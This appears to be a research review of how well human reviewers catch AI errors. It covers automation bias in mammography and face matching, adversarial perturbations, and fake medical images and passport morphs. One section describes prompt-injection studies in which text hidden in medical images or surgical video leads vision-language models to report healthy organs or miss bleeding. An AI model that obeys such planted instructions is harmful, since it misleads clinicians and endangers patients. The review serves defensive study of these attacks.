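The volunteers correctly rejected 75% of the non-matching pairs that were labelled as matches, compared with 81% of non-matching pairs without a label. That is a drop of six percentage points, compared with 32 for the missed cancers in Taib's experiment.

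The labels changed how much similarity the volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but did not make them measurably worse at telling faces apart. At the middle of the seven-point answer scale, the shift was one full step, enough to turn "I am not sure" into "somewhat certain" that the faces matched. The volunteers were probably still examining the faces, so an instruction to look more carefully might not remove the bias. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that in an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, people followed an algorithm's labels even when told to ignore them.

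Labels from a human had the same influence as labels from a computer, although more of the volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. The EU's two-person rule may therefore add little if the second officer already knows that a colleague has confirmed the match.

These volunteers were members of the public, not trained officers, and the researchers chose the labels themselves rather than using an algorithm's real mistakes. Real false matches, which often involve lookalikes, may be harder to reject. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that an algorithm's answer influenced people more when the faces were masked. Police often work with poor footage, so they may rely on the software more than the volunteers did with clear photographs.

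### Whether the combination beats the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged well beyond reading images. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

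| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended heavily on whether that was the person or the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments in which people classified birds in photographs. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, another AI was also right 73% of the time alone, but people alone were right 55% of the time and the two together 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

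Reviewers are least likely to improve on the best AI systems, which weakens the argument that human review makes decisions more accurate. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* says that modern face-recognition systems are often much better than the average person at matching faces, so a reviewer who only compares the same two faces may well make the decision less accurate. These experiments did not measure other kinds of checks, such as a detective checking an alibi.

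The participants may also have had too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Results tended to be better in those conditions, by a *g* of 0.34, with an uncertainty range from no difference to 0.69. None of the studies had varied the feedback experimentally. In practice, many reviewers also get little feedback. A radiologist who accepts a wrong all-clear may not learn about the cancer until two years later, if at all.

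### Reviewing reports that an AI has drafted

Newer models draft a full report on an image for a radiologist to edit and sign. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes MAIRA-X, which does this for chest X-rays. Radiologists who rated its drafts found critical errors in 4.6% of them, compared with 3.0% of the reports that other radiologists had written for the same X-rays.

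Whether a reviewed draft is safer than an ordinary report then depends on what share of the faulty drafts reviewers correct. If they corrected 71% and added no errors, about 13 in 1,000 drafts would still contain a critical error, less than half the rate in the radiologists' reports. If they corrected 39%, about 28 in 1,000 would, and most of the advantage would disappear. These percentages come from the mammography experiment and may not apply to written drafts.

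Radiologists may catch mistakes in AI-drafted reports at lower rates. *Augmentation or erosion* suggests that fluent, confident language may make automation bias more likely, but says that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Omissions may be particularly hard to catch. If a draft leaves out a fractured rib, no sentence prompts the radiologist to look there, much as no mark draws attention to a tumour that the AI missed on a mammogram.

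### How far the experiments apply to real work

The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms in Taib's experiment and on 12 of the 40 main ones in Dratsch's. Few hospitals would buy a system that was wrong so often. Readers who noticed the errors may have become more suspicious of it than they would be at work, in which case the experiments understate the bias.

Radiologists also read mammograms differently in a test than in live screening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, they read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than usual. Without AI, they found many more of the cancers than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women, but raised many more false alarms. AI support reduced their sensitivity by 7%, raised their specificity by 28% and cut their average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. These changes go in the same direction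 as those in Taib's experiment on the software's mistakes, but because radiologists read so differently in a test, neither experiment can show how often they would catch those mistakes in live screening.

Nobody is harmed when a radiologist misses a cancer in an experiment. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, or they might make them defer to the AI to avoid blame, as the experiments with jurors suggest. Agarwal and colleagues offered some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. Their participants were also about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, so the lack of consequences may matter less than expected. Still, a bonus is a weak substitute for the risk of harming a patient or being sued.

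Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce. Roy and colleagues cite a large study by Fenton and colleagues of older mammography software, in which accuracy was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That software was much less capable than today's, so the result is more a warning about promising new tools than an estimate for current ones. Eisemann and colleagues learned from users that some radiologists in the German screening programme used the AI viewer to read examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. A simple comparison of readings with and without AI would therefore compare women whose examinations already differed.

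### What would settle the question

A randomised trial could measure the catch rate directly. The software would score every mammogram, but radiologists would see its output for only a random half of the women. After two or three years, researchers would identify the cancers the software had missed and compare how many the radiologists had found with and without its output. Hiding the output at random would avoid the German problem, and the software would make mistakes at its natural rate.

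Such a trial would have to be large. If 8 in every 1,000 women have a cancer that appears at screening or within two years, roughly the Swedish figure, and the software misses 15% of those cancers, only 1.2 in every 1,000 women would have a cancer that counts towards the comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 71% to 39%, the trial would need about 34 such cancers in each group, or some 28,000 women. The Swedish trial had nearly twice as many women per group. A drop from 71% to 61% would still matter to patients, but detecting it would take about 290,000 women in each group.

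Police forces could learn a good deal about whether officers catch the software's mistakes, without running an experiment, if they kept better records. For each match, an officer would record a judgement of the two faces before seeing the software's score and another afterwards, and the force would later add whatever independent evidence showed about the suspect. The records would have to cover rejected matches as well as those that led to arrests.

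## Manipulations that mislead the model but not the eye

Reviewers miss some of the AI's ordinary mistakes because they find the same images difficult, as the pathologists in the lung-tissue experiment did. Some manipulated images, however, mislead the model but look normal to a person, who can read them about as well as the originals.

An image with an adversarial perturbation looks ordinary to the reviewer, though perhaps a little grainy. An image with a hidden instruction contains writing that the model follows but the reviewer overlooks or takes for a routine label. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In both cases the tumour or weapon is still visible to a person.

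### Why a reviewer should do well here

If a manipulation makes the AI miss every cancer in a set of scans, however easy or hard to see, a radiologist who misses 20% of cancers when reading alone should catch the other 80%. In the earlier example of ordinary mistakes, the same radiologist caught only 44% of the cancers the AI missed, because the two tended to miss the same ones.

Recent evidence suggests that people read such images independently of the model. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of models trained to resist perturbations confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two models' answers, with no time limit. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The models predicted it about 50% of the time, which is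 no better than chance.

That contrast arose partly because the researchers picked images on which those particular models disagreed. Seventeen models that weren't used to make the pictures agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The pictures were also artificial, and participants saw no AI answer beside them.

The reviewer does not have to notice the manipulation itself, and people are bad at noticing weak ones. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people who had seen examples beforehand judged whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. More than 80% of their answers were right for the strongest perturbations, but they did poorly on the weakest, which still cut one ordinary model's accuracy from 74% to 0.15%.

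If an attacker subtly alters a scan so that the AI misses a tumour, a radiologist can still see the tumour and reject the AI's report, even without noticing the alteration. That protects the patient, but the radiologist will probably blame ordinary bad software. Unless somebody investigates why the software failed, the hospital may not learn that it is under attack.

### Hidden instructions in medical images

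*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four general-purpose models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. The researchers then added an instruction, either in the image or in the accompanying text, to report a healthy organ, and ran 594 such attacks.

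| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the instructions written in the images were easy to read, while Clusmann and colleagues described others as "non-obvious to human observers". They reported no test of whether doctors would notice them. They also had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, but this failed to protect three of the four models. The second copy was given the same image, which contained the same instruction. A doctor who reads the instruction has no reason to obey it, which is an advantage of human review over review by another AI. The researchers recommend that human experts check highly critical decisions.

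Some of the same researchers later reached a less hopeful conclusion about surgery. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 clips of surgical and endoscopic video. When a false status message stayed on screen throughout a clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, and the weaker GPT-o4-mini-high's fell from 65% to 24%. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally warned that the message looked inconsistent. Companies have since released much stronger models, which may resist such messages better.

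In a smaller test on ten clips of bleeding, the researchers made the writing look like a routine readout from the surgical equipment. GPT-o4-mini-high recognised the bleeding 50% of the time, down from 80%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped only from 100% to 93%. Zhang and colleagues argue that human oversight of the video display is not a sufficient safeguard, because a surgical team might not notice such writing.

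They did not test any surgical teams, and their argument does not account for the possibility that a surgeon who overlooks the writing will still see the blood. The danger is greater if the surgeon is relying on the software for a warning and looking at something else when the bleeding starts. Radiologists similarly miss more cancers when their software has marked nothing. The opposite attack, a false message that there was bleeding, cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3% on clips without any, but it is easier to catch because the alarm prompts the surgeon to look.

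Nobody knows how common these attacks are. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on their prevalence or their effects outside experiments.

### Whether perturbations also influence people

Human review protects against these manipulations only if they don't also mislead the reviewer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 38 people saw pictures of animals and vegetables for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They chose wrongly more often when the pictures had been altered to mislead models. With unlimited time, people could generally still recognise what was in the altered pictures.

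Several of the same researchers studied the question again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The first row of this table appears to use the 2018 data. "Control" is the same perturbation flipped upside down, which adds just as much noise but has little effect on the models.

| Viewing time | Participants | Task | Result |
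|---|---|---|---|
| 63–71 milliseconds | 38 | Choose between two labels | Error rate 4 to 9 percentage points above control |
| Unlimited | About 50 | Choose between cat and dog | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% with control |
| Unlimited | 389 | Say which of two near-identical pictures looks more like, say, a cat | Choice followed the weakest perturbation 52% of the time |

The perturbations in the first two rows were strong enough for people to see, and the researchers think noise covering useful parts of the picture may have caused the extra errors people made with unlimited time. The perturbations in the last row were 16 times weaker. Chance in that test is 50%, so they swayed about two choices in every hundred. A neural network followed the same kind of perturbation 85.3% of the time.

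The task in the last row was also designed to expose very small influences. Neither picture showed a cat, so a participant who recognised the object still had to guess. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures, participants made few errors, even with perturbations eight times as strong. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and models on a range of adversarial images fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for how they had chosen the images and the answer options.

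These results are reassuring for images with clear content. Even the fastest typical readings in the German screening programme, at 16 seconds, were more than 200 times as long as the glimpses in the 2018 experiment. A small effect might still change the decision of a radiologist who is unsure whether a faint shadow matters, but none of these experiments used medical images.

The gap between people and models could also narrow as models come to perceive images more as people do. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a model whose perception was unusually close to people's. Perturbations that fooled it often changed what people saw as well, so that a picture of a house looked like a road to both. This observation was informal, and the results of Reznik and colleagues suggest that models trained to resist perturbations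 still perceive images very differently from people. But if a developer made a model more human-like to protect it, the only attacks that still worked might be ones that also fool human reviewers.

### What the reviewer has to do

To catch the error, the reviewer must look at the image, be able to read it, and keep to that reading after seeing the AI's answer. If *v* is the share of cases in which the reviewer examines the image, *r* the chance of reading it correctly alone and *k* the chance of keeping a correct reading, the catch rate is roughly:

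*c* = *vrk*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist examines 90% of the images properly, reads 80% of those correctly and keeps 90% of the correct readings. The catch rate is then about 65%, but it falls to 36% if the radiologist is busy and properly examines only half the images.

Reading the AI's report is no substitute for examining the image. A model that has followed a hidden instruction can describe a diseased liver as healthy in a fluent report with no contradictions for a doctor to find. The doctor who ordered the scan may receive only the report, and can then catch the error only if it conflicts with the patient's symptoms.

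Reviewers' competence varies more than their job titles suggest. Almost anyone can see that a student is holding a bag of crisps, so a guard with a clear picture needs little training to reject a false weapon alert. Howard's experiment with volunteers showed that comparing strangers' faces is harder, even without a misleading suggestion. A radiologist can read a scan that would mean nothing to the guard or the volunteers.

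Many people use AI because they can't judge the image themselves. Someone who photographs a mole and asks a chatbot whether it is dangerous sees the true image, but can't tell whether the answer fits it. If *r* is 10% and the other invented numbers stay the same, the catch rate is 8%. The staff of a clinic that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist are in a similar position. AI is especially useful in such places because nobody there can read the image, but that also means a person's approval offers little protection against manipulation. Similarly, most people who saw the bird photographs couldn't have told a wrong species name from a right one.

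An experiment on AI explanations in *When AI Persuades* (2026) offers some support for this. Participants who relied on their own knowledge gave correct answers an average trust score of 5.76 and wrong answers 4.47. Those who relied on their trust in the AI trusted correct and wrong answers about equally.

### Plausible wrong answers

Attackers can aim for a wrong answer that looks reasonable. A radiologist would reject a report that called a chest scan a giraffe, but might accept one that called a small tumour a blood vessel. When the software in Taib's experiment missed a cancer, readers did about as badly as if they had kept only 55% of their correct readings. These misses were ordinary mistakes, but a reviewer who sees no mark on the image can't tell an ordinary miss from one caused by an attack.

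The closest thing to a direct test is now old. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) showed crowdworkers perturbed photographs of everyday things with the model's label for each, and asked whether the label was relevant. The workers agreed with 22% of the labels. This is hard to compare with the experiments on ordinary mistakes. The catch rate would be 78%, higher than in most of those experiments, if every label had been wrong, but some were partly right. For instance, the model labelled a jeep with a red cross on it an ambulance. The workers also had no diagnosis to make and no reason to defer to the model.

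A high confidence score can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people wrongly relied on an overconfident AI 41% of the time, compared with 28% when its confidence matched its accuracy. Only 26% of those who worked with the overconfident AI recognised the problem. The experiment did not involve manipulated images, but manipulating an image can also make a model confidently wrong. If people review only the cases where the model's confidence is low, they might never see such an error.

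Software can automate part of the reviewer's check. MirrorCheck (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) generates a new picture from the model's description and flags the original image as suspicious if the two differ too much. Its detection rates ranged from 65% to 99% across models and attacks. It would probably have trouble detecting a plausible medical error, such as describing a lung with a small tumour as healthy, because the generated picture would look very much like the original.

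### Explanations that mislead

Some systems show the reviewer an explanation map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) found that such maps helped people catch the AI's errors on images that models tend to misread. People tend to assume that the AI reasons as they do, and a map can show them that its answer depended on the wrong part of the image.

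Maps can also make a wrong answer look better than it is. When Stock and Cisse replaced the whole photograph with only the parts that had most influenced the model, workers agreed with 31% of the labels instead of 22%. Some fragments revealed an object that was there, while others left out surroundings that would have shown the label to be wrong. Stock and Cisse present this as a benefit because the model's mistakes became easier to understand, but it would also make those mistakes harder for a reviewer to catch. Showing the map beside the full image would preserve the context.

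An explanation map would not help if it were false. McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) warn in *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* that explanation maps are themselves prone to adversarial attack. A reviewer might then take a map that points to a sensible part of the scan as confirmation. If the radiologist reads the scan before opening the map, that reading doesn't depend on the map.

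### The missing experiment

Few if any studies have measured how often reviewers catch an AI's error when they see the perturbed image beside its output. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that engaged seriously with human factors. Their search relied partly on automatic filtering, so it may have missed some. Most of the studies they found that involved people tested the people and the models separately, as Elsayed and Veerabadran did. Such tests show whether a manipulation changes what people see, but not whether people defer to a model it has fooled.

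An experiment could separate the two effects by using old scans with known diagnoses, so no patient is at risk. Each radiologist would see a given patient's scan in only one of four versions, assigned at random.

| | No AI output | Wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan | How well radiologists read the scan alone | How far a wrong output misleads them |
| Manipulated scan | Whether the manipulation changes what they see | How often they catch the error under attack |

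If radiologists did equally well on manipulated and unmanipulated scans without AI but much worse when shown the AI's wrong output, the problem would be deference to the AI, and hiding the output until they had recorded their own reading might solve it. If they did worse on the manipulated scans even without AI, hiding the output would not be enough. The researchers would need to run the comparison separately for perturbations and hidden instructions, and for plausible and absurd errors. Most of the other scans should come with correct outputs, to keep the radiologists from becoming unusually suspicious and to measure how often they wrongly override the AI.

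The study would need about 290 readings in each of its two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. If each radiologist read five scans in each version, that would take about 60 radiologists, and somewhat more in practice because one person's readings tend to be similar. Measuring ordinary mistakes in live screening would take a far larger trial, because the researchers would have to wait for errors instead of creating them. A second group, of nurses or patients who can't read scans, would show how much of the protection depends on competence. The researchers could also ask everyone who rejected an output what they thought had gone wrong, and count how many would have reported it.

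## Altered and synthetic images that mislead people too

If someone has removed a tumour from a scan, a radiologist who reads it carefully will reach the same wrong conclusion as the AI. Skill at reading images can make matters worse, since a good radiologist is more likely to notice a small tumour that someone has added. The reviewer has to doubt the image itself to catch either error.

A fake may be an altered image, which keeps most of a real scan or photograph, or a synthetic one. Researchers usually test people on both kinds by mixing fakes with real images and asking which are which. These tests are easier than ordinary work in one respect, because the participants know that some images may be fake.

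### Diagnosing a fake correctly

Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues asked 17 radiologists from six countries to diagnose 154 X-rays of various parts of the body and rate their quality. ChatGPT had generated half of the X-rays, but the researchers did not at first warn the radiologists that any were synthetic. They then asked whether the radiologists had noticed anything unusual. Seven had realised that some X-rays were AI-generated, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

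The 41% that news reports often give for this result is the share of radiologists who noticed that there were fakes, after each had seen 77. It is easy to mistake for the share of fakes that the radiologists spotted. That share would be about 0.5% if each of the seven who noticed had spotted only one fake, and would reach 41% only if each had spotted all 77.

The radiologists' diagnoses were right about 92% of the time on both real and fake X-rays, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*. The "right" diagnosis for a fake is whatever the image appears to show, so a radiologist who correctly reads a fake X-ray of a fracture will report a fracture the patient may not have.

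This part of the experiment is closest to ordinary practice, because the radiologists were making diagnoses and had no reason to suspect the images. But they did not see an AI's reading beside each X-ray. If an AI had reported the same fracture, they would probably have been even less suspicious.

### When people know to look for fakes

In the second part, the researchers told the radiologists that some X-rays were synthetic and asked them to identify those. Their average accuracy was 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Individuals ranged from 58% to 92%, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). On another 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by RoentGen, a specialised Stanford generator, average accuracy was 70%. Even after the warning, the radiologists missed one in five fakes, Tordjman told Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

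Tordjman said the fakes often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones, straight spines and symmetrical lungs. Fractures were unusually clean and often ran through only one side of the bone. A reviewer who relies on such signs will do worse as generators improve, and may already do worse on images taken mostly from a real patient.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that second possibility in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. They used two commercial models to produce chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. The models made half from a written description alone and half from the same description plus a healthy person's real X-ray. Four radiologists then judged 1,600 X-rays one at a time, 1,280 of them fake.

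The radiologists identified 45.0% of the fakes and correctly accepted 92.4% of the real X-rays. They identified 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those that started from a real scan. Wang and colleagues suggest that the real scan supplied believable anatomy and texture, so the model only had to add the disease. The radiologists' agreement about which of these images were fake was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether a particular fake was caught therefore depended heavily on who read it.

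Five years earlier, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, altered real mammograms by adding or removing signs of cancer. They first tested the images on a diagnostic model. Of 363 mammograms that the model had classified correctly, it misclassified 251 (69.1%) after they were altered. It missed the cancer in 42 of 44 images from which the visible signs had been removed, and wrongly found cancer in 209 of 319 cancer-free images to which signs had been added.

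Zhou and colleagues then showed 436 mammograms, half of them altered, to five radiologists who specialised in breast imaging. The radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. They did not diagnose the images or see the model's answers, so the experiment does not show how many fakes would have got past the model and a radiologist working together.

Two other experiments included more complex scans. Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams gave 182 radiologists an online test with 20 synthetic and 10 real images. The radiologists classified 91% of X-rays and 88% of ultrasound images correctly, but only 77% of MRI scans and 70% of CT scans, according to EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*. The synthetic images came from an older generator trained almost entirely on images of normal anatomy. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows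 tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists did little better than chance when judging synthetic MRI scans that software had produced from other MRI scans.

Scientists have the same difficulty with research images. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether peer reviewers would notice a figure that AI had altered to reverse a study's result. They took 52 images from 16 published studies and made a false version of each. Some were western blots, in which dark bands indicate how much of a protein a sample contains, and the others were photographs of tumours grown in laboratory animals. They showed all 104 images to 24 active peer reviewers who had doctorates and knew these kinds of image well.

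| Images | Readers | Share of images that were fake | Fakes identified | Real images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered mammograms | 5 radiologists | 50% | 29–71% | 61–100% |
| Scans of several kinds | 182 radiologists | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Chest X-rays | 4 radiologists | 80% | 45% | 92% |
| MRI scans | 2 neuroradiologists | 50% | 19% | 83% |
| Research images | 24 researchers | 50% | 38.5% | 61.5% |

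The last two columns need to be read together, because someone who called every image fake would identify all the fakes but also flag every real image. The peer reviewers called 38.5% of the false images fake, and also 38.5% of the real ones. Their overall accuracy was 50.5%, so their suspicion of an image was no evidence that it was fake. The neuroradiologists flagged fewer images but were no better at telling them apart, flagging 19% of the fakes and 17% of the real scans.

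The readers in the table can't be ranked against each other because they saw different fakes from different generators. Luo and colleagues also kept only the forgeries that looked convincing. That makes people look worse at spotting forgeries in general than they are, but a real forger would presumably discard the unconvincing ones too.

### Whether experience and training help

Years of experience made no difference in Tordjman's experiment or in Cronshaw and Williams's, but specialist knowledge helped slightly. In Cronshaw and Williams's experiment, radiologists correctly classified 80.7% of images from their own specialty and 76.9% of other images. In Tordjman's, specialists in bones and joints did better than the others.

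Zhou and colleagues tried a simple form of training. After the first test, each radiologist studied 100 real mammograms, each shown beside its altered version and an image highlighting the differences. They had no teacher and no written explanation. They then took a second test with 440 new mammograms.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes identified before training | Fakes identified after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
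|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Two of the five identified more fakes after training, and the least experienced identified far fewer. But one of those two, a radiologist with 13 years' experience, mainly became more suspicious of all the images, catching 14 more of every 100 fakes but also rejecting 16 more of every 100 real images. Only the one with 12 years' experience clearly became better at telling fakes from real images. Five people are too few to show what training does in general, and a course with explanations might work better.

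Taking longer did not help much either. In the first test, the least accurate radiologist was the slowest, at 136 minutes, or about 19 seconds per image, and the most accurate was the fastest, at 51 minutes. Extra time can help a reviewer who is rushing past a visible tumour, but it is little use to one who does not know what a fake looks like.

### Blended faces in passport photographs

Passport offices have a similar problem with morphs, photographs that blend two people's faces so that the result resembles both. If a morph ends up on a passport, both people may be able to use it. The passport is genuine, so checking its paper and printing won't reveal the morph. The danger is greatest when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and race, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, guidance by Ngan and Grother (2025) for the US National Institute of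 Standards and Technology (NIST).

Face-recognition algorithms have become much more accurate over the past seven years, but even the best are still highly susceptible to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. A border guard who double-checks the software's match will also see a real resemblance between the traveller and the photograph.

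*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) tested people who check identities for a living. In one experiment, 469 of them, from more than 40 countries, judged whether a photograph was a morph by comparing it with a trusted one, such as a picture from an automated border gate. In the other, 410 judged a single photograph on its own, as staff must when someone sends in a picture with an application. The researchers had carefully removed visible flaws from many of the morphs. Accuracy here is the average of the share of morphs detected and the share of genuine photographs accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

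| Group | Accuracy with a trusted second photograph | Accuracy with a single photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Border guards | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport and visa case handlers | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Face-comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Students | 56.9% | Not tested |

The paper reports identical scores for border guards and for a mixed group of other staff, so one set may be a misprint, but the general result does not depend on it. Across all the staff, average accuracy was 64% with the second photograph and 59% without it. Even with a photograph to compare, participants missed 35% to 39% of the morphs, depending on how the researchers had prepared the images.

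Passport officers also make mistakes with unaltered photographs. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They did no better than students. A morph is probably harder to reject because part of the face belongs to the traveller.

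People seem to catch far more morphs when they have been warned about them. Godage and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants who knew nothing about morphs accepted 68% of evenly blended faces as a match. In a second group, which had received a warning and some tips, the error rate was 21%. Experiments with forewarned participants may therefore overstate how many morphs staff catch at work.

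Practice may help too. In the experiment with a second photograph, average accuracy rose from 57.5% over the first hundred pairs to 69.5% over the fourth hundred. The website showed participants their scores as they went, feedback that border guards rarely get. But Godage and colleagues report that Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, found no clear improvement after a training session. Repeated practice with feedback may help more than a single session, or participants may have learned to recognise the style of one set of morphs.

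### People against automated detectors

Godage and colleagues ran four detection algorithms on their photographs. Two compared each photograph with a second one. The better of these was about 98% accurate, far better than the staff, while the other labelled every photograph a morph and so scored 50%. The remaining two used single photographs and scored between 57% and 73%, compared with 54% to 58% for people on the same kinds of image. One of them reached its best score while rejecting 77% of the genuine photographs, too many for any passport office to accept.

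The 98% also comes from a single collection of morphs. Ngan and Grother report that single-photograph detectors often do very badly on morphs made with software they were not trained on. Detectors that compare two photographs are less affected, because they use the person's identity and depend less on traces left by particular software. Their accuracy ranges from 72% to 90% across different kinds of morph, according to Help Net Security's *New NIST guide explains how to detect morphed images*.

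Detectors of fake medical images vary just as widely in accuracy. Tordjman and colleagues gave their ChatGPT-generated X-rays to four general-purpose models. GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, was 85% accurate and GPT-5 83%, both above the radiologists' average of 75%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. Companies have since released stronger models, but also better image generators.

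Luo and colleagues tested three commercial detectors on the research images that the peer reviewers could not reliably tell apart as real or fake. The detectors gave a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image 79%, 73% and 49% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best detector did much better than the reviewers, but Luo and colleagues still thought it too unreliable for a journal to act on its results alone.

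The company behind that detector, AI or Not (2026), had announced a few months earlier that its tool caught every fake X-ray in a test on images from Tordjman's study and classified 95% of the images correctly. If half the images were real, as in the original experiment, the tool must have wrongly flagged about 10% of the real ones. A hospital or journal can't assume that a detector that does well on one kind of image will do well on another.

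On present evidence, the best detectors spot fakes better than the average person, while the worst are useless. People are still needed to investigate the images that detectors flag. How many of the fakes missed by a detector a reviewer would catch is unknown, because these experiments compared average scores and did not report how often people and detectors missed the same fakes.

### When fakes are rare

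In all the experiments on medical images, at least half of the images were fake. The share in a hospital's own archive is presumably tiny, and this changes what a reviewer's suspicion is worth. If a share π of images is fake, and the reviewer flags a share *s* of the fakes and a share *f* of the real images, the share of flags that are correct is:

π*s*/(π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

Wang's radiologists flagged 45.0% of the fakes and 7.6% of the real X-rays. If radiologists with the same rates checked 100,000 X-rays, 100 of which were fake, they would flag 45 of the fakes and miss 55. They would also flag about 7,600 of the 99,900 real X-rays, so only about one flag in 170 would be correct.

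| Share of X-rays that are fake | Fakes flagged per 100,000 X-rays | Real X-rays flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the experiment | 36,000 | 1,520 | 96% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 6,840 | 40% |
| 1% | 450 | 7,524 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 7,592 | 0.6% |

The radiologists were almost always right when they called an X-ray fake in the experiment, but with the same skill they would almost always be wrong where fakes are rare. An X-ray they flag is still about six times as likely to be fake as it was before the flag. That can justify a quick check, such as looking up where the file came from, but not refusing treatment or accusing a patient of fraud. At ten minutes per check, investigating every flag would take about 1,270 hours, or 28 hours for each fake caught.

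Requiring two radiologists to agree before anyone investigates would reduce false alarms. If their judgements were independent, they would both flag about 580 real X-rays instead of 7,600, and one flag in 30 would be correct. But they would catch only 20 of the 100 fakes.

These rates would probably change in real work. Wang's radiologists knew they were looking for fakes, and most of what they saw was fake, although nobody told them the proportion. Radiologists who seldom see a fake would be less suspicious, so they would probably raise far fewer than 7,600 false alarms but also catch fewer than 45 fakes. A flag would be right more often than one time in 170 only if false alarms fell by a larger proportion than catches. Wang and colleagues expect flags to be less reliable where fakes are uncommon.

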